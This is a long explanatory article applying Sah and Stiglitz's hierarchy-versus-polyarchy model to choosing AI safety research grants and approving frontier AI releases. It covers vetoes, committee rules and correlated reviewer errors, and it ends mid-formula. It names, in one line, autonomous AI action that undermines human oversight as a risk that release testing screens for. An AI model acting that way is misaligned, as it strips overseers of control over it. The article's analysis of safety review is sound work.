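# Centralized and Decentralized Selection of AI Safety Research and AI Deployment Approvals

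## What does it mean to centralize a funding or release decision?

In the economics of organizations, centralization concerns who has the authority to decide and how the judgments of several people combine into one decision. Two such decisions in artificial intelligence are which safety research to fund and which systems to release to the public. In both, fallible people evaluate proposals or systems whose worth nobody yet knows. The number of evaluators and whether one approval is enough or all must agree affect how often they reject something good and how often they approve something bad.

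Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend for them. The philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, describes the danger as systems that "might pursue goals that no one gave them" and harm people in the process. Interpretability, one branch of the field, is the study of what happens inside a neural network.

In 2023 four researchers asked for six months of funding on Manifund, a website where donors fund charitable projects. They wanted to study neural networks during training, an unusual approach to interpretability, and look for phase transitions, abrupt changes that they believed gave rise to a network's internal structure. A reader could reasonably have supported or rejected the proposal. The team had just run a conference on the underlying mathematics, with about 140 people online and 40 in person. But nobody knew how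 common phase transitions were or whether they made a good target for alignment work, as Timaeus, the organization that grew out of the proposal, conceded at its launch. The researchers had no other funding, only similar requests pending with two other funders.

If one funder had held all the money for alignment research and its expert had found this objection decisive, the project would not have been funded. With several funders, the researchers could have tried another after the same refusal. According to Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026), individuals with budgets on the site gave the project $143,000 in August 2023, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund added $455,000 that autumn. In June 2026 Timaeus announced that it was merging into a new organization, Resolution. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports a $160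 million grant for Resolution, the funder's largest ever for AI safety. Manifund raises money for the program that made the first grant, so it has an interest in telling this story. The later grants are also evidence only that other funders came to like the work, not that the research has made any AI system safer.

A release decision arises when a company has trained a frontier model, one of the most capable at the time, and wants to let outsiders use it. The company can offer the model through an app or an interface on which other firms build software, or it can publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, so that anyone can run a copy. Before release, its staff test the model for dangerous abilities, choose safeguards and sign off. The abilities that cause the most worry are helping someone build a biological weapon and acting autonomously in ways that undermine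 human oversight. Government institutes in the United States and Britain also test models, although Founders Pledge (2026) notes that they operate voluntarily. Suppose the company's staff judge a model safe but an outside tester has doubts. The model is released if only the company's approval is needed, but held back if the tester must also agree.

### Reviewers in series and in parallel

A reviewer, which economists often call a screen, is a person or body that examines a candidate (a grant proposal or an AI model) and approves or rejects it. A candidate is good if going ahead with it would do more good than harm, and bad if it would do more harm than good. Reviewers cannot observe this directly and must judge from a proposal, some test results and their own experience, so they sometimes reject a good candidate (a false rejection) or approve a bad one (a false approval).

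There are two simple ways to combine two reviewers' answers, which the economists Raaj Kumar Sah and Joseph Stiglitz named hierarchy and polyarchy. In a hierarchy, a candidate goes ahead only if every reviewer approves it, while in a polyarchy one approval is enough.

```
HIERARCHY (reviewers in series)

candidate --> reviewer A --yes--> reviewer B --yes--> goes ahead
                  |                   |
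                  no                  no
                  |                   |
                stops               stops

POLYARCHY (reviewers in parallel)

candidate --> reviewer A --yes--> goes ahead
                  |
                  no
                  |
              reviewer B --yes--> goes ahead
                  |
                  no
                  |
                stops
```

The comparison with electrical circuits comes from *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1984). Current passes through two switches in series only if both are closed, and through two switches in parallel if either is closed.

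Committees lie between these extremes. Under a k-of-n rule, a candidate goes ahead if at least k of n reviewers approve it, so a panel of five that funds whatever three members like uses a 3-of-5 rule. The rule gives the same approvals as a hierarchy when k equals n, and the same as a polyarchy when k is 1. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) points out that the workload differs, because every member of a committee reads every proposal, whereas the upper level of a hierarchy reads only what the lower level has passed. If the first of two reviewers turns down 80 proposals out of 100, the hierarchy needs 120 readings, while a two-member committee that requires unanimity needs 200 to reach the same result.

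A veto point is a person or body whose refusal alone stops a candidate. Every reviewer in a hierarchy is a veto point, but no reviewer is one in a polyarchy of two or more reviewers or on the 3-of-5 panel.

The wording of a rule can mislead, because much depends on what happens when nobody acts. Suppose a law lets a developer release a new model unless two agencies both object. Either agency can let the model out by not objecting, so the arrangement is a polyarchy, even though giving two agencies the power to object sounds strict. If one objection were enough to stop the model, it would be a hierarchy. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985), a revised version of their working paper, states the general result: a polyarchy that works by acceptances is equivalent to a hierarchy that works by vetoes, and vice versa, provided that coordination costs nothing.

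In practice, coordination takes some effort. A firm that can approve a candidate by itself doesn't have to tell anyone what it has rejected, but a body with a veto has to make sure the others learn of its refusal. A reviewer who never looks at a candidate is counted as rejecting it if candidates need acceptances, and as approving it if they go ahead unless vetoed.

### Where the model came from

In *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985), Sah and Stiglitz wanted to compare economic systems, not ways of making decisions about grants or AI. The well-known Lange-Lerner-Taylor theorem held that a competitive capitalist economy and a socialist economy that used prices would behave in essentially the same way. Sah and Stiglitz objected that its models of the two systems left out the most important differences between them. In conventional theory, a manager looks up the right technique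 in a book of blueprints and never gets it wrong. Sah and Stiglitz started instead from the premise that "to err is human" and asked how the errors of people in an organization combine.

Their basic example is a new product. In a market economy, if one firm rejects a profitable idea, another may still take it up. If a single agency makes all such decisions, an idea it rejects goes unused. Unprofitable ideas also get more chances in a market. So if the reviewers in both systems are equally skilled and equally strict, the polyarchy accepts more of the good candidates and more of the bad ones. Which system is better depends on how many of the candidates are good, how much a good one gains and a bad one loses, and which mistake reviewers are more prone to make. If reviewers never made mistakes, both systems would select the same candidates.

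The main article, *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), appeared in the *American Economic Review*, and the 1988 article extended the analysis to committees.

Sah and Stiglitz make two simplifying assumptions that matter for AI. First, reviewers tell one another only yes or no, because sharing everything they know would take too much effort or be impossible. Second, reviewers all want the same thing and disagree only in judgment. Sah and Stiglitz were explicit about this shared objective, and they left incentives aside because other economists were already studying them. The second assumption fits experts at a charitable foundation fairly well, but it fits a company reviewing its own product much less well, because the company earns money if the product is approved. Applied to releases, the model covers honest misjudgment but not the temptation to ignore problems.

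Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, gave two real cases. Almost all the major office-equipment companies failed to see a market for photocopying, and Xerox was the exception. Two economics journals rejected Fischer Black and Myron Scholes's now-landmark paper on pricing financial options before one of them changed its mind. These cases illustrate how a second chance can rescue a good idea, but they cannot show that second chances do more good than harm overall. People remember rejected ideas that turned out to be brilliant, but nobody keeps a comparable list of the poor ideas that a dozen firms sensibly refused and a thirteenth accepted. The Black-Scholes case is also a slightly odd fit for polyarchy, because the journal that eventually accepted the paper had already rejected it.

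### Three meanings of "centralized"

Sah and Stiglitz called hierarchies "centralised" and polyarchies "decentralised". Everyday usage is looser. "Centralised" can mean that there are few deciders, that several deciders must approve a proposal in turn, or that one owner holds the money or authority, and people arguing about AI governance easily switch between these meanings.

Sah called a society more centralized if fewer people held authority over it. He compared those people to investment managers who each look after an equal share of a country's wealth. If the managers are equally good on average, having fewer of them leaves the expected return unchanged but makes the results more volatile, since one very good or very bad manager counts for more. This effect comes from reduced diversification and does not depend on anyone needing another person's consent.

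Whether deciders sit in series is a separate question. Three government agencies with separate heads, staffs and budgets, each able to block the release of a model, are decentralized in membership. But a model must get past all three, so together they act as a hierarchy, even though no agency outranks another. The word "hierarchy" is misleading because here it refers to the path a candidate must take and requires no chain of command. The same thing happens inside companies. Sah warned that where the technical, marketing and finance departments can each kill a project, the gates an innovation has to pass through may be too narrow.

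A foundation with a single owner can still act as a polyarchy if it lets ten staff members each award grants as they see fit. Manifund does something close to this, called regranting, in which it delegates donors' money to individuals who decide independently. For its 2025 round, Manifund (2025) had raised $2.25 million and named ten regrantors, most of them working in AI safety, with at least $100,000 each. An applicant rejected by nine of them can still get money from the tenth.

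The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does the reverse. Its Alignment Project combines £27 million from several partners, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, but all applicants must pass the same stages, one after another. In the first round, UK AISI received more than 800 applications, invited 101 of them to submit full proposals and funded 60.

Sah and Stiglitz argued that central ownership can do worse than independence, even though a single owner can copy the independent arrangement by setting up a polyarchy. An owner with the right to intervene will also come under an obligation to intervene when things look wrong, and must gather information to do so. The two arrangements are equivalent only if the owner firmly commits to staying out.

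Regranting shows the difficulty on a small scale. Manifund reviews its regrantors' recommendations before it pays out, so a grant recommended by any of the ten must pass a second reviewer. The program stays close to a polyarchy if that review catches only legal and similar problems, but it would become a set of two-step hierarchies if Manifund often refused grants on their merits. Manifund also chooses the regrantors, and it considers who gets a budget the most important choice it and its donors face. Ten people picked by one organization may share more of its tastes than ten unconnected funders would, although Manifund says it looks for people who cover different places, subjects and employers.

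Most real systems mix these forms. Sah and Stiglitz loosely described a market economy as a polyarchy of hierarchies, with many firms that can each take up an idea and layers of approval inside each firm. AI is broadly similar. Several funders operate in parallel, and some of them select in stages. Several companies can each release a powerful model, and a release may need more than one approval inside the company. To predict the errors of such a system, it is more useful to know what one approval allows and what one rejection blocks than whether people call the system centralized.

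The practical questions are whether more independent funders would build a better and more diverse portfolio of alignment research, and whether more veto points would prevent the approval of dangerous AI releases. The answers may well differ, because a new funder gives a proposal another chance of approval, while a new veto point adds another way for a release to be blocked. A bad grant usually wastes some money and some researchers' time, while wrongly rejecting a proposal may end a line of work that nobody else will pursue. A dangerous release can hurt people who had no part in the decision, and a company cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them. Someone could therefore consistently favor both many funders and many veto points.

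But this contrast has exceptions on both sides. The researchers who proposed developmental interpretability acknowledged to Manifund that their results might inadvertently speed up the development of more capable AI, and budgeted for a study of that risk. A veto that blocks a safe model denies people any benefits it would have brought.

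## How do the errors of several reviewers combine?

Sah and Stiglitz describe a reviewer by two pass rates, the probability p1 of approving a good candidate and the probability p2 of approving a bad one. A reviewer with some skill has a p1 higher than p2. A perfect reviewer has p1 = 1 and p2 = 0, while one who tosses a coin has 0.5 for both. The false rejection rate is 1 − p1, and the false approval rate is p2.

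The arithmetic below assumes that reviewers are independent: among good candidates, one reviewer's verdict gives no clue to another's, and likewise among bad ones. It also assumes that each reviewer's pass rates are the same in every arrangement. Neither assumption is quite realistic. Reviewers who rely on the same test results tend to make the same mistakes, and people may judge differently when they know a colleague will check their work. But the simple case isolates the effect of the arrangement.

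### From one reviewer to several

If two reviewers each independently approve a candidate with probability p, a candidate that needs both approvals (reviewers in series) passes with probability p². When one approval is enough (reviewers in parallel), the candidate fails only if both reject it, which happens with probability (1 − p)². It therefore passes with probability 1 − (1 − p)², or p(2 − p).

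The two acceptance probabilities differ by p(2 − p) − p² = 2p(1 − p), which is the probability that the two reviewers disagree. The arrangement matters only when they disagree, in which case a polyarchy approves the candidate and a hierarchy rejects it. A polyarchy therefore accepts more good candidates and more bad ones, as long as reviewers sometimes disagree about each kind. Sah and Stiglitz add that this is true wherever one draws the line between good and bad.

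Committees need a longer formula. The probability that exactly j of n reviewers approve is C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j), where C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j people out of n. To find how often a k-of-n rule approves a candidate, Sah and Stiglitz add up these probabilities for every vote that is large enough:

```
P(approve) = sum, for j = k to n, of  C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j)
```

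If at least two of three reviewers must approve, the sum is 3p²(1 − p) + p³. The general sum reduces to pⁿ for a hierarchy of n levels, where every level must approve, and to 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ for a polyarchy of n units, where one approval is enough.

Suppose each reviewer approves 80 percent of good candidates and 20 percent of bad ones.

| Arrangement | Share of good candidates approved | Share of bad candidates approved |
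|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Two in series | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| Two in parallel | 0.96 | 0.36 |
| Two of three | 0.896 | 0.104 |

Adding a second reviewer reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If the two work in series, so that both must approve, false approvals fall from 20 percent to 4 percent and false rejections rise from 20 percent to 36 percent. If they work in parallel, so that either can approve, false rejections fall to 4 percent and false approvals rise to 36 percent.

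The two-of-three rule lowers both errors to about 10 percent because a third opinion breaks ties and each reviewer here is right more often than wrong about both good and bad candidates. If each reviewer approved only 40 percent of good candidates, majority voting would lower that to 35 percent.

### When a second chance is worth more than a second check

To compare the arrangements by their results, Sah and Stiglitz need three more numbers: the share of candidates that are good (α), the gain from approving a good one (x1) and the loss from approving a bad one (x2). The average value of an arrangement, per candidate, is αx1 times the share of good candidates it approves, minus (1 − α)x2 times the share of bad ones. Subtracting the hierarchy's value from the polyarchy's gives

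```
2 × [ p1(1 − p1) × α × x1  −  p2(1 − p2) × (1 − α) × x2 ]
```

The first product is what the polyarchy gains from good candidates on which the reviewers disagree, and the second is what it loses from bad candidates on which they disagree. The polyarchy is better if the gain exceeds the loss.

In the simplest case, half the candidates are good, and a good one gains as much as a bad one loses. The polyarchy's advantage then has the same sign as p1(1 − p1) − p2(1 − p2) = (p1 − p2)(1 − p1 − p2). Since p1 is higher than p2, the polyarchy does better exactly when p1 + p2 is less than 1.

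This condition means that reviewers are strict, in the sense that they are more likely to reject a good candidate than to approve a bad one. Suppose strict reviewers approve half of the good candidates and a tenth of the bad ones, and each good approval gains 1 while each bad approval loses 1. Two such reviewers in parallel yield 0.28 per candidate, and two in series yield 0.12. Parallel review does better because each reviewer rejects many good candidates that the other may approve. For lenient reviewers, who approve nine tenths of the good candidates and half of the bad ones, the two figures are reversed, because a second check now catches many bad approvals.

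The reviewers in the table above fall on the boundary, since 0.8 + 0.2 = 1. Two of them therefore yield 0.30 either in series or in parallel. One alone yields the same, so a second reviewer doesn't improve the result. A majority of three yields 0.40.

Sah and Stiglitz thought the conditions favoring polyarchy were the more plausible ones. However, they were thinking of economic projects such as new products, and p1 + p2 < 1 is the right test only when the stakes are equal and half the candidates are good. Neither is likely to be true of research proposals or AI models.

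### The same reviewers with two jobs

Suppose one research proposal in ten is good. Funding a good one gains 30, and funding a bad one loses 1, roughly the cost of the grant. Suppose also that reviewers of the same ability decide whether to release AI models, and that nine models in ten are good. Releasing a good one gains 1, and releasing a bad one loses 100. These numbers, like the pass rates of 0.8 and 0.2, are illustrative.

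For two funders in parallel, the average value per proposal is 0.1 × 0.96 × 30 − 0.9 × 0.36 × 1, or 2.56. For two vetoes on a release, it is 0.9 × 0.64 × 1 − 0.1 × 0.04 × 100, or 0.18. The table gives the same calculation for other arrangements. Rejecting everything would score 0 in both columns. The columns use different units, so values can only be compared within a column.

| Arrangement | Research, value per proposal | Release, value per model |
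|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 2.10 | −9.10 |
| One reviewer | 2.22 | −1.28 |
| Two in parallel | 2.56 | −2.74 |
| Three in parallel | 2.54 | −3.99 |
| Two of three | 2.59 | −0.23 |
| Two in series | 1.88 | 0.18 |
| Three in series | 1.53 | 0.38 |
| Four in series | 1.23 | 0.35 |

With two reviewers who are equally skilled at both jobs, parallel review (either can approve) works better for research, and series review (both must approve) works better for releases. Having a single reviewer for releases is worse than banning them, because the harm from the few dangerous models that get through outweighs the benefit of all the good ones.

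In the better arrangement, a third veto on releases raises the value from 0.18 to 0.38, but a fourth lowers it to 0.35 because it blocks some models that are worth releasing. A bad release loses 100 times what a good one gains, so a release is worthwhile only if the odds that the model is good are better than 100 to 1. Before any review, the odds are 9 to 1. Reviewers are four times as likely to approve a good model as a bad one, so each approval multiplies the odds by four and each rejection divides them by four. One approval raises the odds to 36 to 1, which is too low, and a second raises them to 144 to 1. If a third reviewer then objects, the odds fall back to 36 to 1, and the model should not be released. But if three reviewers approve and a fourth objects, the odds are 144 to 1, so the fourth veto blocks a worthwhile release.

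Something similar happens with research funders. Say 100 of 1,000 proposals are good and the rest are bad. If two funders review them in parallel, both reject only 4 of the good ones and 576 of the bad ones. A third funder who reviewed those 580 would support about 3 good proposals, for a gain of 96, and about 115 bad ones, for a loss of 115. Each additional funder leaves a smaller share of good proposals for the next, so a late funder needs to be stricter or better informed than the early ones.

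Which arrangement is better depends on the made-up numbers. With these pass rates, parallel beats series whenever approving a randomly chosen candidate would do good on average. For research, this means a good grant must gain more than nine times what a bad one loses. If a good grant gained only 5, two reviewers in series would yield 0.28 and two in parallel 0.16. Someone who thinks the best alignment research does only modestly more good than a wasted grant does harm should therefore prefer requiring a second reviewer's approval to adding a second independent funder. For releases, series is better when a bad release loses more than nine times what a good one gains.

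The best number of vetoes also varies. Sah and Stiglitz give a formula for it. Write β for (1 − α)x2/(αx1), the total loss from approving every bad candidate divided by the total gain from approving every good one. If reviews are free, the best number of levels in a hierarchy is

```
n = ln( β × ln p2 / ln p1 ) / ln( p1 / p2 )
```

For the release example, β is about 11 and n is about 3.2, which agrees with the table. Raising the loss from a bad release tenfold, to 1,000, raises n only to 4.8, and the best whole number of vetoes is five. Reviewer quality can matter more than the size of the loss. If reviewers approved 90 percent of good models but also half of the bad ones, two vetoes would yield −1.77, and the best number would be seven.

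Some firms have required many approvals. Csaszar (2012), in *Organizational Structure as a Determinant of Performance*, mentions that Procter & Gamble often reviewed new product proposals more than 40 times before they reached the chief executive, and that IBM in its mainframe era let any department veto any project in the firm. If a product needed approval from 40 independent reviewers, and each approved good products 95 percent of the time, only 13 percent of good products would survive. Procter & Gamble's reviewers were presumably not independent, since the company would otherwise have launched very few products.

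### When reviews cost money

If reviews were free, a committee could have hundreds of independent members and require approval from half of them. About 80 percent would vote for any good candidate and about 20 percent for any bad one, so the vote would almost never be wrong. By the law of large numbers, this works whenever the required share of votes lies between p2 and p1. A hierarchy cannot do the same, because each new level rejects some more good candidates. Sah and Stiglitz conclude that organizations stay fallible because reviewing costs money, and their 1988 article is mostly about how to spend a limited reviewing effort. The article also assumes that members' errors are independent. If they are not, a large committee may be little better than a small one.

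They ask how many approvals a committee of fixed size should require. A simple majority is best if β equals 1 and the two kinds of error are equally likely. If β is above 1 and reviewers are more prone to false approvals, the committee should require at least a simple majority. If β is below 1 and they are more prone to false rejections, it should require at most a simple majority. The committee should always require at least as many approvals for a worse pool of candidates as for a better one.

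The two jobs fit this pattern. With three reviewers, the best rule for research, where β is 0.3, is two approvals of three, while the best rule for releases is unanimity. With five reviewers, however, the best rule for releases is four approvals of five. It yields 0.60 per model, compared with 0.38 for unanimity among three reviewers and 0.29 for unanimity among five. Requiring four approvals rejects nearly all bad models without letting one mistaken objection block a good one. A large committee therefore need not give every member a veto, even when false approvals are far worse than false rejections.

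As a committee grows, it should require more approvals, but less than one more for each new member. When the two errors are equally likely, Sah and Stiglitz find that the best rule adds about one required approval for every two new members. In the release example, the best rule goes from three of three to four of five, then to five of seven. If the reviewers' two error rates are equal and both fall, the best rule moves closer to a simple majority. Better reviewers can therefore justify a laxer rule if the old one required more than a majority, or a stricter rule if it required less.

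When the resources used by each review are counted, a committee is at a disadvantage because it reviews every candidate n times. In a hierarchy, a candidate with pass rate p goes through (1 − pⁿ)/(1 − p) reviews on average. A polyarchy stops at the first approval, so the average is (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)/p.

Suppose that reviewing a model costs a tenth of what a good release gains. The five-member committee then spends 0.50 per model on reviews, which reduces its value from 0.60 to 0.10. Three vetoes in series need only 2.3 reviews per model on average, because many models fail early, so their net value is 0.15. The cost of reviewing therefore reverses the ranking, and a short series of reviews is favored if thorough testing of a frontier model is expensive.

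Parallel funders do more reading than reviewers in series when most proposals are bad. In the research example, two parallel funders need about 1,740 readings for 1,000 proposals, compared with 1,260 for two reviewers in series. The extra readings are worthwhile as long as one reading costs less than 1.4 times the loss from a bad grant, which is likely if grants are large and proposals are short.

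Sah and Stiglitz also show that when members cost more, the best committee is smaller and requires fewer approvals, with its size falling by more than the number of approvals. When reviews cost more, the best hierarchy has fewer levels and the best polyarchy has fewer units. When the pool of candidates is better, the best hierarchy has fewer levels but the best polyarchy has more units. If most research proposals improved, there would therefore be a case for more funders and for fewer approval stages within each one.

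Besides making errors, reviewers cause delay. Committees are fastest if members don't spend long conferring, because they can all read at the same time. Hierarchies are slowest, because a candidate must pass each level in turn before it goes ahead. Sah and Stiglitz give the example of a patent race, in which a late approval may be worth much less than an early one.

### Structures between the extremes

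Banks and purchasing departments often combine reviewers in series with reviewers in parallel. In *Design of Decision-Making Organizations*, Christensen and Knudsen (2010) extended the analysis to all structures between hierarchy and polyarchy. They proved how to arrange a given number of fallible people to make the whole organization as reliable as possible, and applied the method to a bank. In *Context and Aggregation*, Christensen, Dahl and colleagues (2021) explain that any such organization can be built from pairs in series and pairs in parallel.

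Four of the reviewers from the earlier table could work for two funders, each with a program officer and a director who must both approve a grant. Each funder is a hierarchy, and together they form a polyarchy that funds 87 percent of good proposals and 8 percent of bad ones. The four could instead work for one funder with two stages of review, where either of the two reviewers at each stage can pass a proposal. That funder would fund 92 percent of good proposals and 13 percent of bad ones. The book *Decision making structures. Dealing with uncertainty within organizations* (1996) analyzes structures like the second one under the name "pyramid".

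Both structures make fewer errors of either kind than a single reviewer does. They use the same people and differ only in how those people are arranged. The pyramid is somewhat better at finding good work, and the pair of funders is somewhat better at avoiding bad work. In the research example, the pyramid yields 2.65 per proposal and the pair of funders 2.54. The pyramid is the more permissive structure here even though it has a single funder, so this difference can't be inferred from the number of organizations.

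Sah and Stiglitz suggested, but did not prove, that pure hierarchies and polyarchies might exist despite all these options because simple structures cope better with change. An elaborate structure that suits one pool of candidates may suit the next one badly. They offered this as a subject for research. A later note, *The robustness of optimal organizational architectures* (2001), measures how robust the best structures are to changes in size and finds that pure hierarchies and polyarchies are usually suboptimal.

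The basic model also leaves out differences in what reviewers want. *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption* (Csaszar and Eklund, 2026) studies organizations whose members value the same project differently. It translates each member's preferences into approval probabilities, combines them under a decision rule, and works out what preferences a single person would need to behave like the group. The group acts roughly like the member who values the project least under unanimity, and roughly like the member who values it most in a polyarchy. Unanimity therefore makes the group more risk-averse than its members, while polyarchy makes it more willing to take risks.

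### A test on mutual funds

This is hard to test on real organizations because few keep records of what they rejected. It is hard to find out, for example, which start-ups a venture capital firm turned down. Csaszar studied American mutual funds instead, because they must disclose their holdings. A researcher can therefore see which stocks a fund bought, which it passed over and how each performed afterwards.

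Csaszar analyzed 609 stock funds that made 153,457 decisions to buy between late 2004 and early 2007. He classified each fund by reading descriptions from the research firm Morningstar. A single manager ran 324 of the funds. In 233, several managers decided together, which he treated as requiring unanimity. In the remaining 52, several managers each chose stocks on their own. One of those funds divided its money among five advisers who each picked eight to 15 stocks.

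Csaszar treated all the stocks a fund had held over seven quarters as the list it might have bought from. He counted a false approval when the fund bought a stock that then did worse than the list's average, and a false rejection when it passed over one that did better. He compared each fund's errors with those of 100,000 random portfolios of the same size drawn from the same list, so that funds buying many stocks and funds buying few would be comparable.

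The results went in the direction that Sah and Stiglitz predicted. Funds with independent managers bought an average of 26.1 stocks a quarter, against 15.9 for funds that required agreement. (That is 64 percent more, although Csaszar gives 30 to 50 percent in his text.) The funds with independent managers also had false-rejection scores about 0.16 standard deviations lower, and false-approval scores higher by about the same amount. Funds with one manager fell in between on both errors, but their differences from the funds that required agreement were not statistically significant.

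These effects are small, since structure and all the control variables together explained less than 3 percent of the variation in either error. Csaszar replies that any effect of structure is notable because stock returns are close to random, and he would expect larger effects where judgment matters more. He calculates that reducing an error by 0.15 would raise an annual return from 10 percent to 11.3 percent, but no structure gained this advantage, because a higher rate of one error offset the lower rate of the other. The total error for each type of fund was indistinguishable from that of picking stocks at random. In the model's terms, these managers' p1 was barely above their p2. The study is therefore evidence that structure changes the mix of errors, but it does not show how much skilled reviewers would gain from a well-chosen structure.

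Nobody assigned the funds to their structures, and hardly any changed structure during the period, so other differences between the funds could explain the results. When a description named several managers without explaining how they worked together, Csaszar assumed that they decided by consensus, which must have been wrong for some funds. A preference for volatile stocks could also explain the pattern. Because the error scores already adjust for the number of stocks, a fund with that preference would show more of the big winners and more of the big losers. Csaszar adjusts for how strongly each fund moved with the overall market, but this captures only part of the preference.

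Csaszar also found that structure had no detectable effect on errors in selling, which supports his interpretation. Fund managers told him that they deliberate over what to buy, but that sales are often semi-automatic, triggered by a price limit or tax considerations. If a general taste for volatile stocks explained the difference, one might expect to see some effect on sales too.

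## What changes when reviewers make the same mistakes?

The calculations so far assumed that reviewers make mistakes independently. An extra reviewer helps only by being right about candidates that the others get wrong, so adding one helps less when all the reviewers tend to misjudge the same candidates.

Suppose three reviewers can each veto a release, and each passes 20 percent of dangerous models. If their errors are independent, all three pass a dangerous model 0.8 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). Now suppose that in 30 percent of cases they all rely on the same test result and give the same verdict, and in the rest they judge separately. A dangerous model then gets through about 6.6 percent of the time (0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 0.8), which is about eight times as often, even though each reviewer still passes 20 percent of dangerous models. If the three always agree, the figure is 20 percent,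 and two of the vetoes add no protection.

The table applies this mixture to the earlier examples, in which reviewers approve 80 percent of good candidates and 20 percent of bad ones.

| Cases with one common verdict | Bad models past three vetoes | Good models past three vetoes | Release, value per model | Two funders in parallel, value per proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 51% | 0.38 | 2.56 |
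| 30% | 6.6% | 60% | −0.12 | 2.46 |
| All | 20% | 80% | −1.28 | 2.22 |

When reviewers share verdicts, more good models also get through, because fewer are blocked by one reviewer's mistake. But the harm from the extra dangerous releases far outweighs this benefit. When 30 percent of verdicts are shared, giving three reviewers a veto is worse than banning all releases. Adding more vetoes doesn't help, because at least 6 percent of dangerous models would still get through. A second research funder is still worthwhile, but it adds 0.24 per proposal instead of 0.34.

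### A common factor behind the votes

Reviewers seldom copy one another outright, but they often lean the same way to some degree. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, add this partial dependence to Sah and Stiglitz's model. Each reviewer forms a hidden score for each candidate:

```
score = √ρ × W + √(1 − ρ) × ε
```

W is a latent common factor, a random number that is the same for every reviewer of a given candidate. It could stand for the effect of a misleading test result that they have all read. The other random number, ε, differs from reviewer to reviewer. Both follow the standard bell curve. A reviewer approves if the score is above a cut-off, which is lower for good candidates than for bad ones so that the pass rates come out at p1 and p2. (Li and Hai count the scores in the opposite direction, which makes no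 difference to the results.)

The error correlation ρ is the share of the variation in scores that comes from the common factor. Reviewers err independently when ρ is 0, and they nearly always vote alike when it is close to 1, so any k-of-n rule then gives nearly the same result as a single reviewer. The yes-or-no votes are less correlated than the hidden scores that ρ describes. For reviewers who pass 20 percent of bad candidates, a ρ of 0.6 gives a correlation of about 0.37 between votes. If three such reviewers each had a veto, they would together pass 6.4 percent of bad candidates, about the same as in the 30 percent mixture.

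Li and Hai use one correlation between reviewers' mistakes for good candidates, ρG, and another for bad ones, ρB. The two could easily differ, because reviewers may all miss the same well-hidden flaw in a bad candidate but may reject good candidates for different reasons.

They judge a voting rule by its loss, which is the share of good candidates it rejects plus κ times the share of bad ones it approves. The weight κ is the same quantity as β in the previous section, which was about 11 in the release example and 0.3 in the research example. As κ rises, the best rule never becomes laxer, whatever the correlations between reviewers' mistakes.

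With independent errors, a large enough committee is almost never wrong. Correlation puts a floor under its error rate. As a majority committee grows, the individual parts of the scores average out, but W remains, and if W is large enough to mislead the typical reviewer, it misleads most of the committee at any size. For reviewers who are each right with probability p, the floor is

```
error of an infinitely large majority = Φ( −Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ )
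```

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If each reviewer is right 80 percent of the time and ρ is 0.6, the floor is about 14 percent, compared with 20 percent for one reviewer alone. Cleverer counting cannot remove the problem. Li and Hai prove that if errors are correlated on both good and bad candidates, every rule that uses only the votes leaves some loss, however many reviewers vote.

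Unanimous approval can also be weak evidence. Five reviewers in the release example again give one common verdict in 30 percent of cases. If four approve and one objects, they must have judged separately, so each vote counts in full and the odds that the model is good rise from 9:1 to 576:1. If all five approve, they may have judged separately or made one shared mistake, so the odds rise only to 70:1. A release needs 100:1 in this example, so the model with one objector is the better one to release.

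In Li and Hai's model, where dependence between reviewers is a matter of degree, an additional approval can lower the probability that a candidate is good only if errors on bad candidates are more strongly correlated than errors on good ones. In their example with nine reviewers, eight approvals are better evidence than nine. If the two correlations are equal, each additional approval raises the probability that the candidate is good.

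### A test with 28 language models

Li and Hai then measured the correlations among AI reviewers. They had 28 language models approve or reject 1,557 items with known answers. The four tasks were checking claims against evidence, checking math solutions, reviewing programs, and telling true answers from common misconceptions. Half the math solutions contained a planted arithmetic error, and 157 of the 357 programs contained a planted bug. Each model voted on each item four times, once at its most predictable setting and three times with some randomness, for 174,384 votes in total.

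Among the 20 models with published weights, pairs from different families had an average correlation of about 0.58 on good items and 0.60 on bad ones. When Li and Hai sampled one model repeatedly, the median correlation was 1.00 and the mean 0.84, so asking it three times and taking the majority was hardly better than asking once. Enlarging a committee of different models from three members to 25 reduced the loss by only 11 to 21 percent in three of the tasks and slightly increased it in mathematics, where many small models were close to guessing.

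The comparison of ways to choose k used half of the items to estimate pass rates and correlations, and the other half to measure losses. The losses given here are averages over values of κ from 0.25 to 4, multiplied by 100. Simple majority voting had a loss of 60.25. Choosing k to suit the costs, while assuming independent errors, reduced this to 52.50, and using the measured correlations as well reduced it to 50.77. More than four-fifths of the improvement came from weighing the two kinds of error correctly. Once a committee's members are in place, then, knowing their correlations improves the choice of voting rule only a little. Shared errors may still do a lot of harm, which this comparison can't show because all three methods were tested on the same correlated committees.

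The figure of 0.6 is not an estimate for a safety board, although the same mechanism would operate there. A board's members may be people, and unlike these committees, they can confer and read long reports instead of answering in one word. About half of the test items were bad, whereas dangerous models may be rare, and the highest κ tested was well below the value of 11 in the release example. Nobody has hundreds of past releases with reliable labels from which to estimate a board's correlations. The method also fails for reviewers who approve nearly everything, as would a board that has seldom refused a release, because they leave too few rejections to compare.

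### How many independent reviewers is a panel worth?

Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, uses what he calls a decision circuit, a diagram of who judges at each stage, how their scores combine and who advances. Each reviewer sees a candidate's true quality distorted by lasting bias and by chance. Everyone holds part of the bias, the members of a panel share another part, and the rest belongs to the individual. Averaging the scores gradually removes chance variation and individual bias, but the shared parts remain however many people join. If ρ is now the correlation between the members' biases, leaving aside the part that everyone holds, a panel of k reviewers removes bias as well as this many independent reviewers would:

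```
effective panel size = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]
```

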